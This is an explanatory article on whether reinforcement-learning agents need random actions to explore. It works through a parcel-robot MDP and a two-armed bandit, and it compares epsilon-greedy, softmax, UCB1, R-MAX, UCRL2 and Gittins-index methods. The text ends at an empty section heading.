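# Are stochastic actions essential for reinforcement learning?

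## What is a stochastic action, and what exactly is in dispute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its later behaviour to collect more reward in total. The reward indicates only how good the chosen action was, and nobody shows the agent the right one. To learn about other actions, the agent has to try some of them, even when they look worse at the moment. Taking an action for what it may teach is called exploration, and acting on what the agent has already learned is called exploitation.

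A stochastic action is one that the agent draws from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different choices. Most reinforcement-learning programs use stochastic actions to explore. Researchers disagree about whether learning requires them or whether they are only the easiest way to make an agent try different actions.

### A robot with two routes

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

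A robot that carries parcels from a loading bay to a front desk can leave the bay by the corridor or the lift. The lift takes it to an upper landing, where it chooses again, between a ramp and a back passage.

| State | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | Corridor | Parcel delivered | 6 |
| Bay | Lift | Robot reaches the landing | 0 |
| Landing | Ramp | Parcel delivered | 12 if the ramp is clear (4 times in 5), 2 if it is crowded; 10 on average |
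| Landing | Passage | Parcel delivered | 3 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it gives a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state; a deterministic policy gives one fixed action for each state. To compare actions whose effects come later, one uses the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Future rewards usually count for a little less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Two equations tie the values together:

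$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lift is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ if the robot then takes the ramp, but only $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ if it takes the passage. The corridor is worth 6 either way, so which is better depends on what the robot does after the lift.

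A robot with the table could work all this out before leaving the bay. A learning robot lacks the table and must estimate $Q$ from its own deliveries. It is greedy if it always takes the action with the highest current estimate, regardless of how uncertain that estimate is.

The usual measure of learning performance is regret, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes as the performance lost by using a learning policy instead of an optimal one from the outset. A robot that sticks to the corridor gets a reward of 6 per delivery when it could get 9, so its regret grows by 3 each time and reaches 300 after a hundred deliveries. Exploration also adds to regret when the robot tries an action that turns out to be worse, but it may reveal a better action, so that regret grows more slowly later.

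### Three ways to act at random

Suppose the robot has used the corridor several times and the lift once. On that trip it took the ramp and found it crowded. It now values the corridor at 6 and, from that single trip, the lift at $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The estimate for the lift is badly wrong, and a greedy robot would not take the lift again to correct it.

The simplest remedy is called epsilon-greedy. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks uniformly among all $k$ available actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate:

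$$\pi(a|s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/k & \text{for the greedy action,}\\ \varepsilon/k & \text{for each other action.}\end{cases}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the robot takes the lift on 5% of its deliveries, because it picks at random on 10% of them and half of those picks are the corridor. It would take the lift just as often if its estimate for the lift were 5.9 or minus 100. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* describes this as a weakness of the method, since it may be more sensible to use trials on the actions that look promising.

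Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann exploration, ties the odds to the estimates:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the differences affect the choice. At $\tau = 1$ the robot takes the lift about 1.5% of the time, and at $\tau = 10$ about 40%. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the choice becomes greedy. Neither formula has a term for how often the agent has tried an action, so the lift, which the robot has taken once, has the same probability as it would after a thousand trips with the same average. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls both methods "dithering" and says that dithering algorithms never rule out a bad action.

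The third way suits actions that are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle, where nobody can list the options. The agent computes one action and adds noise to it:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \sigma\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

In this formula $\mu$ is a deterministic policy, $\xi_t$ is a draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian) and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. If the robot's policy gives a speed of 1 metre per second and $\sigma$ is 0.1, about two thirds of its actual speeds lie between 0.9 and 1.1. DDPG and TD3, two widely used algorithms that learn deterministic policies, explore this way, according to *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026). The noise need not be independent from one step to the next. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), the original DDPG used noise that drifts, so a push in one direction lasts for a while.

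That paper contrasts added action noise with a second family of methods, which reward the policy itself for staying random. They rely on policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are. For a list of separate actions it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s),$$

which is zero for a deterministic policy. For the epsilon-greedy robot above it is about 0.20, and for one that tosses a fair coin between corridor and lift, 0.69. Action noise, by contrast, stays outside the learning objective, and *Mind Your Entropy* calls it blind and ad hoc for that reason.

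Computers make all these draws with pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed formula produces from a starting seed. In practice, then, it matters that the variation is unrelated to the agent's estimates, not that it is truly random. Softmax odds depend on the estimates, but the pseudo-random number used to pick an action from those odds does not.

### The finished policy can do without chance

On one point there is no disagreement. Every finite, fully observed MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Belomestny and colleagues state the result for the discounted case and add how to find such a policy: take the optimal action values $Q^*$, the highest that any policy can reach, and in each state choose an action with the greatest $Q^*$. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

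$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The earlier formula for $V^\pi$ shows why. The value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the actions it mixes, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. If the robot takes the lift with probability $p$ and always follows it with the ramp, it earns $9p + 6(1-p)$ on average, which is greatest at $p = 1$. If two actions tie for best, a random policy that mixes them may also be optimal, but it is never needed. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives the same guarantee for tasks with a fixed number of steps, although there the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain. The guarantee can fail outside its conditions, such as when the agent cannot see the whole state.

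Randomness left in the finished policy reduces reward. Suppose the robot has learned every value correctly but keeps its $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, at the landing as well as at the bay. It then earns about 8.55 per delivery instead of 9, and this loss continues for as long as it runs. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to learn a stochastic policy and then deploy only its deterministic version.

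So the dispute concerns learning. According to the survey by Belomestny and colleagues, if an agent's estimates of $Q^*$ are off by at most $\delta$, the greedy policy based on them loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the optimum. Greedy behaviour is therefore nearly optimal when the estimates are good, but they have to be good for every state and every action, including the actions that the greedy policy never takes. The robot's estimate for the corridor is exact, but its estimate for the lift is off by 7.2, and that error costs it money. The robot lacks coverage, which means that its data do not contain enough of the actions and states needed to recognise a better policy.

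An agent can get that coverage and still learn a deterministic policy, because the policy that gathers the data (the behaviour policy) can differ from the one being learned (the target policy). The robot might choose its moves by epsilon-greedy while learning the value of a policy with no randomness. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) describes this arrangement for continuous actions, with a deterministic target policy that learns from the data of a stochastic behaviour policy. The dispute is over whether the behaviour policy has to be stochastic.

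### A fixed policy and a fixed rule for learning

Much confusion comes from the word "deterministic", which people apply to two different things. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, $a = \mu(s)$. If the robot's policy gives "corridor" at the bay, then it takes the corridor on every delivery, and its data will never include the lift. A deterministic learning rule maps the whole history to the next action:

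$$a_t = f(s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t).$$

Under one such rule, the robot takes the corridor for its first twenty deliveries, the lift and ramp for the next twenty, the lift and passage for twenty more, and from then on whichever route had the best average. The rule is deterministic, but the robot leaves the bay by the corridor on its twentieth delivery and by the lift on its twenty-first. The rule is crude, since it tries the passage as often as the ramp, but it collects data on everything the robot can do. Even a sound argument that a fixed deterministic policy cannot discover better actions therefore does not apply to rules of this kind.

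Chance can also enter a learning system from sources other than the action, such as the environment. Whether the ramp is crowded on a given trip is random, so two robots following the twenty-trip rule may settle on different routes even though neither ever made a random choice.

Randomness can enter through a policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that define it. A designer can change those numbers at random, let the resulting policy act deterministically for a whole delivery or longer, and then change them again. This is called parameter-space exploration, and Montenegro and colleagues compare it with action-space exploration. The robot's speed would be a little high or low throughout a trip, in a way that depends on the state, whereas action noise would make it jitter from moment to moment.

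Training has its own sources of chance, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which a program replays stored experience. *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL* (2018) shows how easily exploration could be credited to the wrong source. Its experiments used a network that estimates action values on the mountain-car task, in which a weak engine must rock a car up a hill. They found that exploratory behaviour could arise from the network's architecture without random actions, and that random starting weights alone were not enough to get the car to the goal. The paper suggests that the network may have begun with optimistic estimates and kept them for places the car had not yet visited. A claim that an agent learned "without randomness" therefore needs to specify which of these sources was switched off.

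### The two positions

The case for stochastic actions starts from the fact that an agent learns only about the actions it takes. If it calculates which neglected action to try next, it must rely on its own estimates, which are least reliable where it has little data. If every action instead has some positive probability, the agent will keep trying each one in every state it keeps returning to, however wrong its estimates are. Choosing at random also requires no model of the world and no measure of uncertainty, which can be hard to obtain in a large problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts exploration without any external mechanism as an advantage of stochastic policies.

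The case for deterministic learning is that an agent needs data about the actions it is unsure of, and choosing actions at random is an inefficient way to get it. The agent can instead keep track of what it has tried, work out which actions might still prove better, and test those deliberately, over many steps if necessary. Random draws keep returning to actions already known to be bad, and in a physical machine one of them may eventually do damage. Montenegro and colleagues note that stochastic controllers are often undesirable in practice because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. Removing chance does not have to mean learning less. In *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024) built a separate deterministic policy to explore where the agent's value estimates were inconsistent with one another, and found that it could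 outperform epsilon-greedy whether rewards were frequent or rare.

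## Why does an agent that always takes the best-looking action get stuck?

A greedy agent can settle permanently on a worse action after a single unlucky trial. The simplest example is the two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions and no states. The name comes from slot machines, and researchers call the actions arms.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. B averages 0.8 a round, 0.3 more than A. The agent tries each arm once and from then on takes the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.2, its one trial of B gives 0. It then values A at 0.5 and B at 0, so it takes A. Since A's average stays at 0.5, the agent never takes B again. This event alone gives an expected loss of $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ a round, or about 60 over 1,000 rounds.

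The full loss is somewhat higher, because a lucky first trial does not make the agent safe. If B pays 1, 0 and 0 on its first three trials, its average is one third and the agent leaves it then. Count each payment from B as a step up and each failure as a step down. If the agent takes B when the averages tie, it abandons B once the count falls below zero. The probability $h$ that the count ever falls one step below its starting point satisfies

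$$h = 0.2 + 0.8\,h^2,$$

since either the first step is down, or it is up and the count must then fall by two. The solution that applies here is $h = 0.25$. The agent therefore abandons the better arm in a quarter of all runs, and its expected loss approaches 0.075 a round. If ties go to A instead, it abandons B in 40% of runs and loses 0.12 a round.

Either way, the expected regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that learns properly has sublinear regret, so its average loss per round tends to zero.

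### Why only the underestimates last

The stuck agent could raise its estimate of B only by trying B again, just as the parcel robot could correct its estimate of the lift only by taking it again. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the agent keeps taking that action. Suppose B gave a reward of 1 with probability only 0.3, so that A was the better arm, but B happened to give the reward on its first trial. The agent would value B at 1 and keep taking it, and the new results would lower the average towards 0.3. On average, it would go back to A after five more rounds, having lost 0.2 in each. The total loss is about 1 however long the agent runs, whereas the underestimate loses 0.3 a round for ever.

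### What random trials repair, and what they cost

Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets the agent recover from wrongly preferring A. While A looks better, the agent still takes B in 5% of rounds, and B's average soon rises above 0.5. Once the agent prefers B, it still takes A in 5% of rounds, which loses an average of 0.015 in reward per round for as long as it runs. Over 1,000 rounds, these needless trials of A lose about 15, and the periods when the agent wrongly prefers A lose about 3 more. The total loss is about 18, compared with almost 75 for the greedy agent.

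But the regret still grows linearly, reaching about 15,000 over a million rounds. A smaller constant reduces the waste but slows the agent's recovery from a wrong choice. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the waste falls to 0.0015 a round, but an agent stuck on A tries B only about once in 200 rounds.

To make the regret sublinear, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink over time. If it has the value $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, the agent takes A with probability at least $\varepsilon_t/2$ in that round, whatever it has learned, so

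$$\text{expected regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\geq\; 0.15 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

The average loss can go to zero only if the average of $\varepsilon_t$ does, but $\varepsilon_t$ must not shrink too fast. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$, the sum of $\varepsilon_t$ over all rounds stays below 1.7, so there is a positive chance that a stuck agent never tries B again. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the sum grows without limit, and the agent keeps returning to both arms. The sum is still only about 14 after the first million rounds, so the needless trials of A add about 2 to the total loss. Recovery is slower, however, and an agent whose first trial of B failed has about a 5% chance of not having retried it by round 1,000.

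The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the general form of this compromise "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Under such a schedule, SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values from the actions the agent actually takes, converges to the optimal values and an optimal policy, at least when it stores a separate value for each state-action pair.

### Sellers who stop learning

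Economists found a related problem in pricing. A seller who does not know the demand for a product learns how customers respond only at the prices it charges. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) treated the choice of price as a bandit problem. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who follows an optimal policy is not, in general, certain to eventually learn the true demand.

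Rothschild's seller is not greedy, because it maximises total discounted profit and will give up revenue now for an experiment that is worth it. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute the incomplete learning to the opportunity cost of experimenting: a test loses revenue now, while its benefit comes later and counts for less. Once the seller is pessimistic enough about the other price, it does better to stop testing, even though it may be wrong. This result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, points out that the Gittins index rule, a standard solution to such problems, leads to incomplete learning only with discounting, and that Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete without it. So an agent that settles on the worse arm may have made no mistake by its own standard.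 Rothschild's seller does fail by the standard of regret, which counts a loss in the distant future as heavily as one today.

A greedy seller, one that always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, can get stuck even when it knows that demand follows one of two curves. In an example from Harrison and his co-authors, the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both curves give a probability of 0.5 at a price of 1. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, its expected revenue is $p(1 - 0.5p)$, which is highest at that same price. A sale is then equally likely under both curves, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief, and it keeps charging 1.

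The seller earns 0.5 per customer at this price. If the first curve is the true one, a price of about 0.78 would earn 0.54, but the seller expects only 0.48 from it. As in the bandit, the seller never corrects this underestimate, even though its two curves relate sales at one price to sales at another. Harrison and colleagues proved that a policy finds the true curve exponentially fast if it always chooses prices at which the two predicted sale probabilities differ by at least a fixed amount. All the policies they considered set the price as a fixed function of the current belief, with no random draw.

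### Models that are right only about what the agent does

A more general version of the same failure occurs in adaptive control, the branch of engineering in which a controller learns about a system while running it. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, considered a system whose unknown parameter belongs to a finite list of candidates, each with its own control law. At every step, the controller finds the candidate that makes the observed history most likely and applies its law. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the controller acts as if its estimate were certain. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate settles on a candidate that correctly predicts the system's behaviour under that candidate's own law, but the candidate may be wrong about the system's behaviour under any other law.

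Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the remaining error can go in only one direction when each law is the best one for its model. Write $J(\theta,\pi)$ for the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\theta$ is true, and $J^\star(\theta)$ for the best that any policy achieves under that model. If the true model is $p$ and the controller settles on model $\theta^*$ with policy $\pi^*$, then

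$$J^\star(\theta^*) = J(\theta^*,\pi^*) = J(p,\pi^*) \leq J^\star(p).$$

The first equality holds because the controller chose the best policy for its model, and the second because the model is right about that policy. The inequality holds because no policy can beat the true optimum. So the controller can end up underestimating what is achievable, but never overestimating it. In the bandit, the stuck agent estimates that the best possible average is 0.5 when it is 0.8.

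Mandl (1974) showed that certainty equivalence succeeds if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, since every action then helps to identify the true model. Mete and colleagues note that even the two-armed bandit violates this condition, because two models can make the same predictions for A but different ones for B.

The condition fails just as easily in physical control. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) examines systems of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ plus noise, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the input. Suppose a controller always applies $u_t = -0.5x_t$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, the next state is $0.5x_t$ plus noise. If $A = 0.75$ and $B = 0.5$, it is also $0.5x_t$ plus noise. The two systems may call for different inputs, but they can't be told apart using data from this controller, however much is collected. The tutorial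 recommends adding an exploratory perturbation to the input because of this lack of identifiability.

Some current deep-learning agents can get stuck in the same way. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) discuss agents such as DreamerV3, which learn a model of their environment from real experience and then train a policy inside that model. They compare this separation of model learning from policy training to certainty equivalence. DreamerV3 acts somewhat randomly because its training rewards policy entropy, but they report that this is often too little when rewards are rare. When they changed the model's training so that its predictions leaned towards high-reward outcomes, the average score on a set of Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of a human player's. This suggests that an agent can act randomly and still explore badly. It doesn't show that agents can do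 without randomness, because the modified agent still chose its actions stochastically.

### When knowing one arm reveals another

In the bandit above, the agent learns nothing about B from A's rewards. In many problems the rewards of different actions are related, so a greedy agent might correct its estimate for one action by trying others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when this is enough to keep the agent from getting stuck. The agent in the paper knows a finite set of possible reward functions, one of which is true. In each round it picks the function that best fits its data by least squares, then takes the arm that is best under that function.

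Whether the agent can get stuck depends on whether the set contains a decoy. A decoy is a false reward function that gives the correct average reward for the arm it ranks best, although that arm is actually inferior. If the agent comes to believe the decoy, it takes that arm, gets the average reward it expected, and keeps taking it. In the example, "A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.2" is a decoy for the truth. If the agent knew beforehand that the two averages add up to 1.3, no decoy could exist, because an average of 0.5 for A would imply 0.8 for B.

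Slivkins and his co-authors proved that without a decoy, greedy regret grows only logarithmically, whatever data the agent starts with. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, then with some probability $p_{\text{dec}} > 0$ it takes the inferior arm for ever. After $t$ rounds, $T_0$ of which supplied the starting data, this gives

$$\text{expected regret} \;\geq\; (t - T_0)\; p_{\text{dec}}\, \bigl(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\bigr),$$

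where $f^*$ is the true reward function, $a^*$ its best arm and $a_{\text{dec}}$ the decoy's.

Knowing how the rewards of different actions are related often doesn't rule out decoys. Suppose a web page has a headline and a picture, each with two versions, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. The reward is $0.6$ times the headline code plus $0.2$ times the picture code, so the best page is $(+1,+1)$, with a reward of 0.8. An agent that shows $(+1,-1)$ gets 0.4. The weights $0.2$ and $-0.2$ are a decoy, because they also predict 0.4 for that page and make it the best one. An agent that believes them cannot discover its error from the page it shows, even though it knows that the reward is a weighted sum. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all instances of such linear problems, and also of problems where the reward is a polynomial or where similar actions have similar rewards. A greedy agent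 sometimes does much better when circumstances vary from round to round.

The theorem establishes whether greedy regret is linear, but gives little indication of its size. The guaranteed minimum for $p_{\text{dec}}$ can be extremely small, and the proof does not estimate the actual value, which is a quarter in the two-armed example. When no decoy exists, greedy choice succeeds because the problem is easy. Any algorithm succeeds there if it drops an arm once it has confidently identified that arm as inferior and knows its average reward.

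*Controller Identifiability* (2026) finds that in linear control, too, the outcome depends on what the agent's own actions allow it to observe. Under the paper's assumptions, a certainty-equivalent controller achieves logarithmic regret if every change in the system that alters the optimal control also shows up in the data from the current control. Otherwise, every controller's regret grows at least as fast as the square root of time.

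### What Q-learning requires

The best-known guarantee that an agent will not get stuck belongs to Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the optimal action values directly. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. In a finite MDP the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if, for each state and action, the step sizes used on its visits add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Steps of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$ meet both requirements.

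*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the steps for an action can meet the first requirement only if the agent takes that action infinitely often, since no step exceeds 1 and the steps must add up to infinity. If the agent takes an action only three times, with steps of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, a quarter of the starting estimate stays in the result permanently. The second requirement makes the later steps small enough for the noise in the rewards to average out.

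This condition concerns coverage and doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) states that the visits may be arbitrary, which is more general than a stochastic rule. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) similarly observes that its proofs, for a method that averages the total rewards of whole episodes, need only that every pair of state and action begin infinitely many episodes. Results about learning in finite time require coverage at a certain rate. For example, *Final Iteration Convergence Bound of Q-Learning* (2022) describes a requirement that there be a period within which the agent can expect to visit every pair at least once.

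A rule without random draws can meet the Q-learning condition. In each state, the agent can cycle through the available actions in a fixed order, taking one per visit. It then tries every action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often, so it also keeps reaching every state those actions can lead to. If it can get from any state to any other, it visits all of them infinitely often. The parcel robot would alternate between corridor and lift at the bay, and between ramp and passage at the landing, and would try everything within four deliveries. It would collect little reward meanwhile, but Q-learning would still find the right values, because the maximum in its update does not depend on what the robot does next.

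Random choice does not guarantee coverage. Under the schedule $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$, every action has a positive probability in every round, but the agent may still abandon B forever.

The usual argument for stochastic actions is that greedy choice fails, so an agent must retry neglected actions, and therefore it must act randomly. The first step is sound whenever the data from one action don't settle the value of another. The second step also assumes that no deterministic rule can schedule the retries well enough. Neither the convergence theorem nor the failure of greedy choice establishes this, and deterministic rules such as upper confidence bounds are candidates, since they use past results to choose which action to try again.

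## Can a deterministic rule explore?

A deterministic rule can explore, and in bandit problems its regret can grow as slowly, up to a constant factor, as that of any rule, random or not. An agent that overestimates an action tends to take it and correct the mistake, but an underestimate can last because the agent avoids the action and gets no new data on it. Under an approach called optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent therefore values each action at the high end of what its data allow and takes the action with the highest such value, so it seldom neglects a good action for long.

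### An upper bound in place of an average

The standard example is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent takes each arm once. From then on it computes an index for every arm $i$ and takes the arm with the highest:

$$\text{index}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

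Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls across all arms. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of $n$ such rewards, the probability of falling short of the true mean by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. With the bonus as $c$, this bound is $t^{-4}$, or one in 10,000 after ten pulls. An arm's true mean is therefore very unlikely to exceed its index.

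In the two-armed example, after A has paid its usual 0.5 and the better arm, B, an unlucky 0, UCB1 continues like this:

| Pull | Index of A | Index of B | Arm taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | A |
| 4th | 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A |
| 5th | 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | B |

A's bonus shrinks each time the agent takes A, while B's bonus grows because $t$ rises and $n_B$ does not. If B fails again on the fifth pull, the agent takes A twice more and returns to B on the eighth. Since $\ln t$ grows without limit, the agent will always return to B eventually, however often B fails. The rule makes no random draws, so a second agent that saw the same rewards would choose the same arms.

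### How slowly the loss can grow

To bound the regret, Auer and his co-authors asked what must be true when the agent takes an inferior arm. Either the best arm's average is unusually low, or the inferior arm's average is unusually high, or the agent has taken the inferior arm so seldom that its bonus still covers at least half the gap between the two means. The first two events have probability at most $t^{-4}$ for any given numbers of pulls, so over all rounds they add only a constant. The last becomes impossible once the agent has taken the inferior arm $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $T$ the number of rounds. Adding up over the arms gives

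$$\text{expected regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\leq\; \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

With the gap of 0.3 in the example, the bound on UCB1's loss is about 370 after a million rounds, while the greedy agent loses about 75,000 and epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ loses about 15,000. UCB1's actual loss is well below its bound. A rough calculation from the two indices suggests that it takes A about 300 times and loses about 90. Over the first 1,000 rounds it loses about 23, slightly more than epsilon-greedy's 18, so UCB1 does better only in longer runs.

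No rule can do much better than logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for certain families of reward distributions, any rule that performs well across the whole family must take each inferior arm $j$ at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{D(p_j\,\|\,p^*)}$$

times in the long run. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from arm $j$ can be told apart from data that the best arm would produce. If it is small, the agent needs many trials to tell the two arms apart. The theorem covers rules that choose at random as well as deterministic ones, so random choice cannot remove the logarithm.

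UCB1 matches this limit's order but not its constant. Suppose A paid 1 with probability 0.5 instead of a steady 0.5. The divergence would be 0.223, and a learner would have to take A about $4.5\ln T$ times. The upper bound guaranteed for UCB1 is $89\ln T$, about twenty times as many. Auer and colleagues also describe a more complicated deterministic rule, UCB2, whose constant can come arbitrarily close to $1/(2\Delta^2)$, which is 5.6 here.

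"Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem" also proves a logarithmic regret bound for a random rule, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ shrinking in proportion to $1/t$. This rule needs to know in advance a positive number no larger than the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. In experiments on seven bandits with two or ten arms, each with 100 runs of 100,000 pulls, it almost always did best when well tuned. But the tuning used information that a learner would not have, because the experimenters set the rule's gap parameter to the true gap and searched for its other parameter separately on each bandit. Its performance fell quickly when the tuning was off. A variant of UCB1 that also uses the observed variance of the rewards did about as well in most cases without such tuning, although its designers could not prove a regret bound for it.

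### Optimism over many steps

In a Markov decision process, an agent may have to pass through several uninformative states before it reaches an informative one, so optimism about a distant state has to affect the choices that lead there. The simplest way to achieve this is to start all the action values too high and act greedily. The agent lowers the value of each action it tries, so untried actions look best, and the usual Q-learning update passes their high values back to earlier states.

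High starting values make an early mistake less likely to last, but they don't rule it out. Suppose the agent in the two-armed example credits B with five imaginary successes before it starts. Real results must then lower the balance of successes over failures by six steps, instead of one, before the agent leaves B. The chance of ever dropping one step was a quarter, so the chance that it ever abandons B falls from $0.25$ to $0.25^6$, or 1 in 4,096. The expected regret is still linear, though with a very small slope, because the agent can still abandon B for good. The imaginary successes count for less as real data accumulate, whereas UCB1's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing.

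R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, builds optimism into its model of the environment. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold $m$, the model treats that action as leading to the highest possible reward at every later step. After that, the model uses the observed rewards and transitions. At each step the agent follows the best policy for the current model, which either earns close to the true optimum or soon leads to an action it has not yet tried $m$ times. The overview *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* groups R-MAX with an earlier result by Kearns and Singh, in which the experience needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

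With $m = 5$, the parcel robot that found the ramp crowded on its first trip would keep using the lift, because one trip is too few for a route to count as known. It would try the ramp four more times and the passage five times before comparing routes. It would still wrongly settle on the corridor if the ramp were crowded on at least three of its five ramp trips, which has about a 6% probability. With $m = 20$ the probability is below 0.1%, but the robot makes four times as many trial deliveries. R-MAX's guarantee therefore holds only with high probability.

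UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) replaces the threshold with confidence intervals that narrow as data accumulate. The agent considers every environment whose rewards and transition probabilities fall within the intervals, finds the one whose best policy would earn the most, and follows that policy. It recalculates whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some problem, so UCRL2's guarantee grows at the best possible rate in $T$ but may be too large by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$. Strehl and Littman (2005) proved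 that a related method, model-based interval estimation, which had already done well in experiments, is efficient even in the worst case.

A Bayes-optimal learner explores without any added bonus. It starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these beliefs after every reward, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting the benefit of what it will learn. With the beliefs included in the state, this is a fully observed decision problem, so the value of a random choice is again an average of the actions' values and cannot exceed the largest. Some deterministic rule is therefore optimal, although computing it is rarely feasible because beliefs can take so many forms. For bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards, Gittins found a shortcut in the 1970s. Each arm gets an index from its own history alone, equal to the best average reward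 obtainable by taking that arm and stopping at a well-chosen moment, with later rewards and rounds both discounted. Taking the arm with the highest index is optimal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent initially considers every success probability for B equally likely. After B's unlucky 0, its expected reward is one third, but its Gittins index is 0.5001, just high enough for the agent to take B again. After a second failure the index is 0.38, and the agent keeps to A for ever, as Rothschild's seller might.

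### A chain that defeats random play

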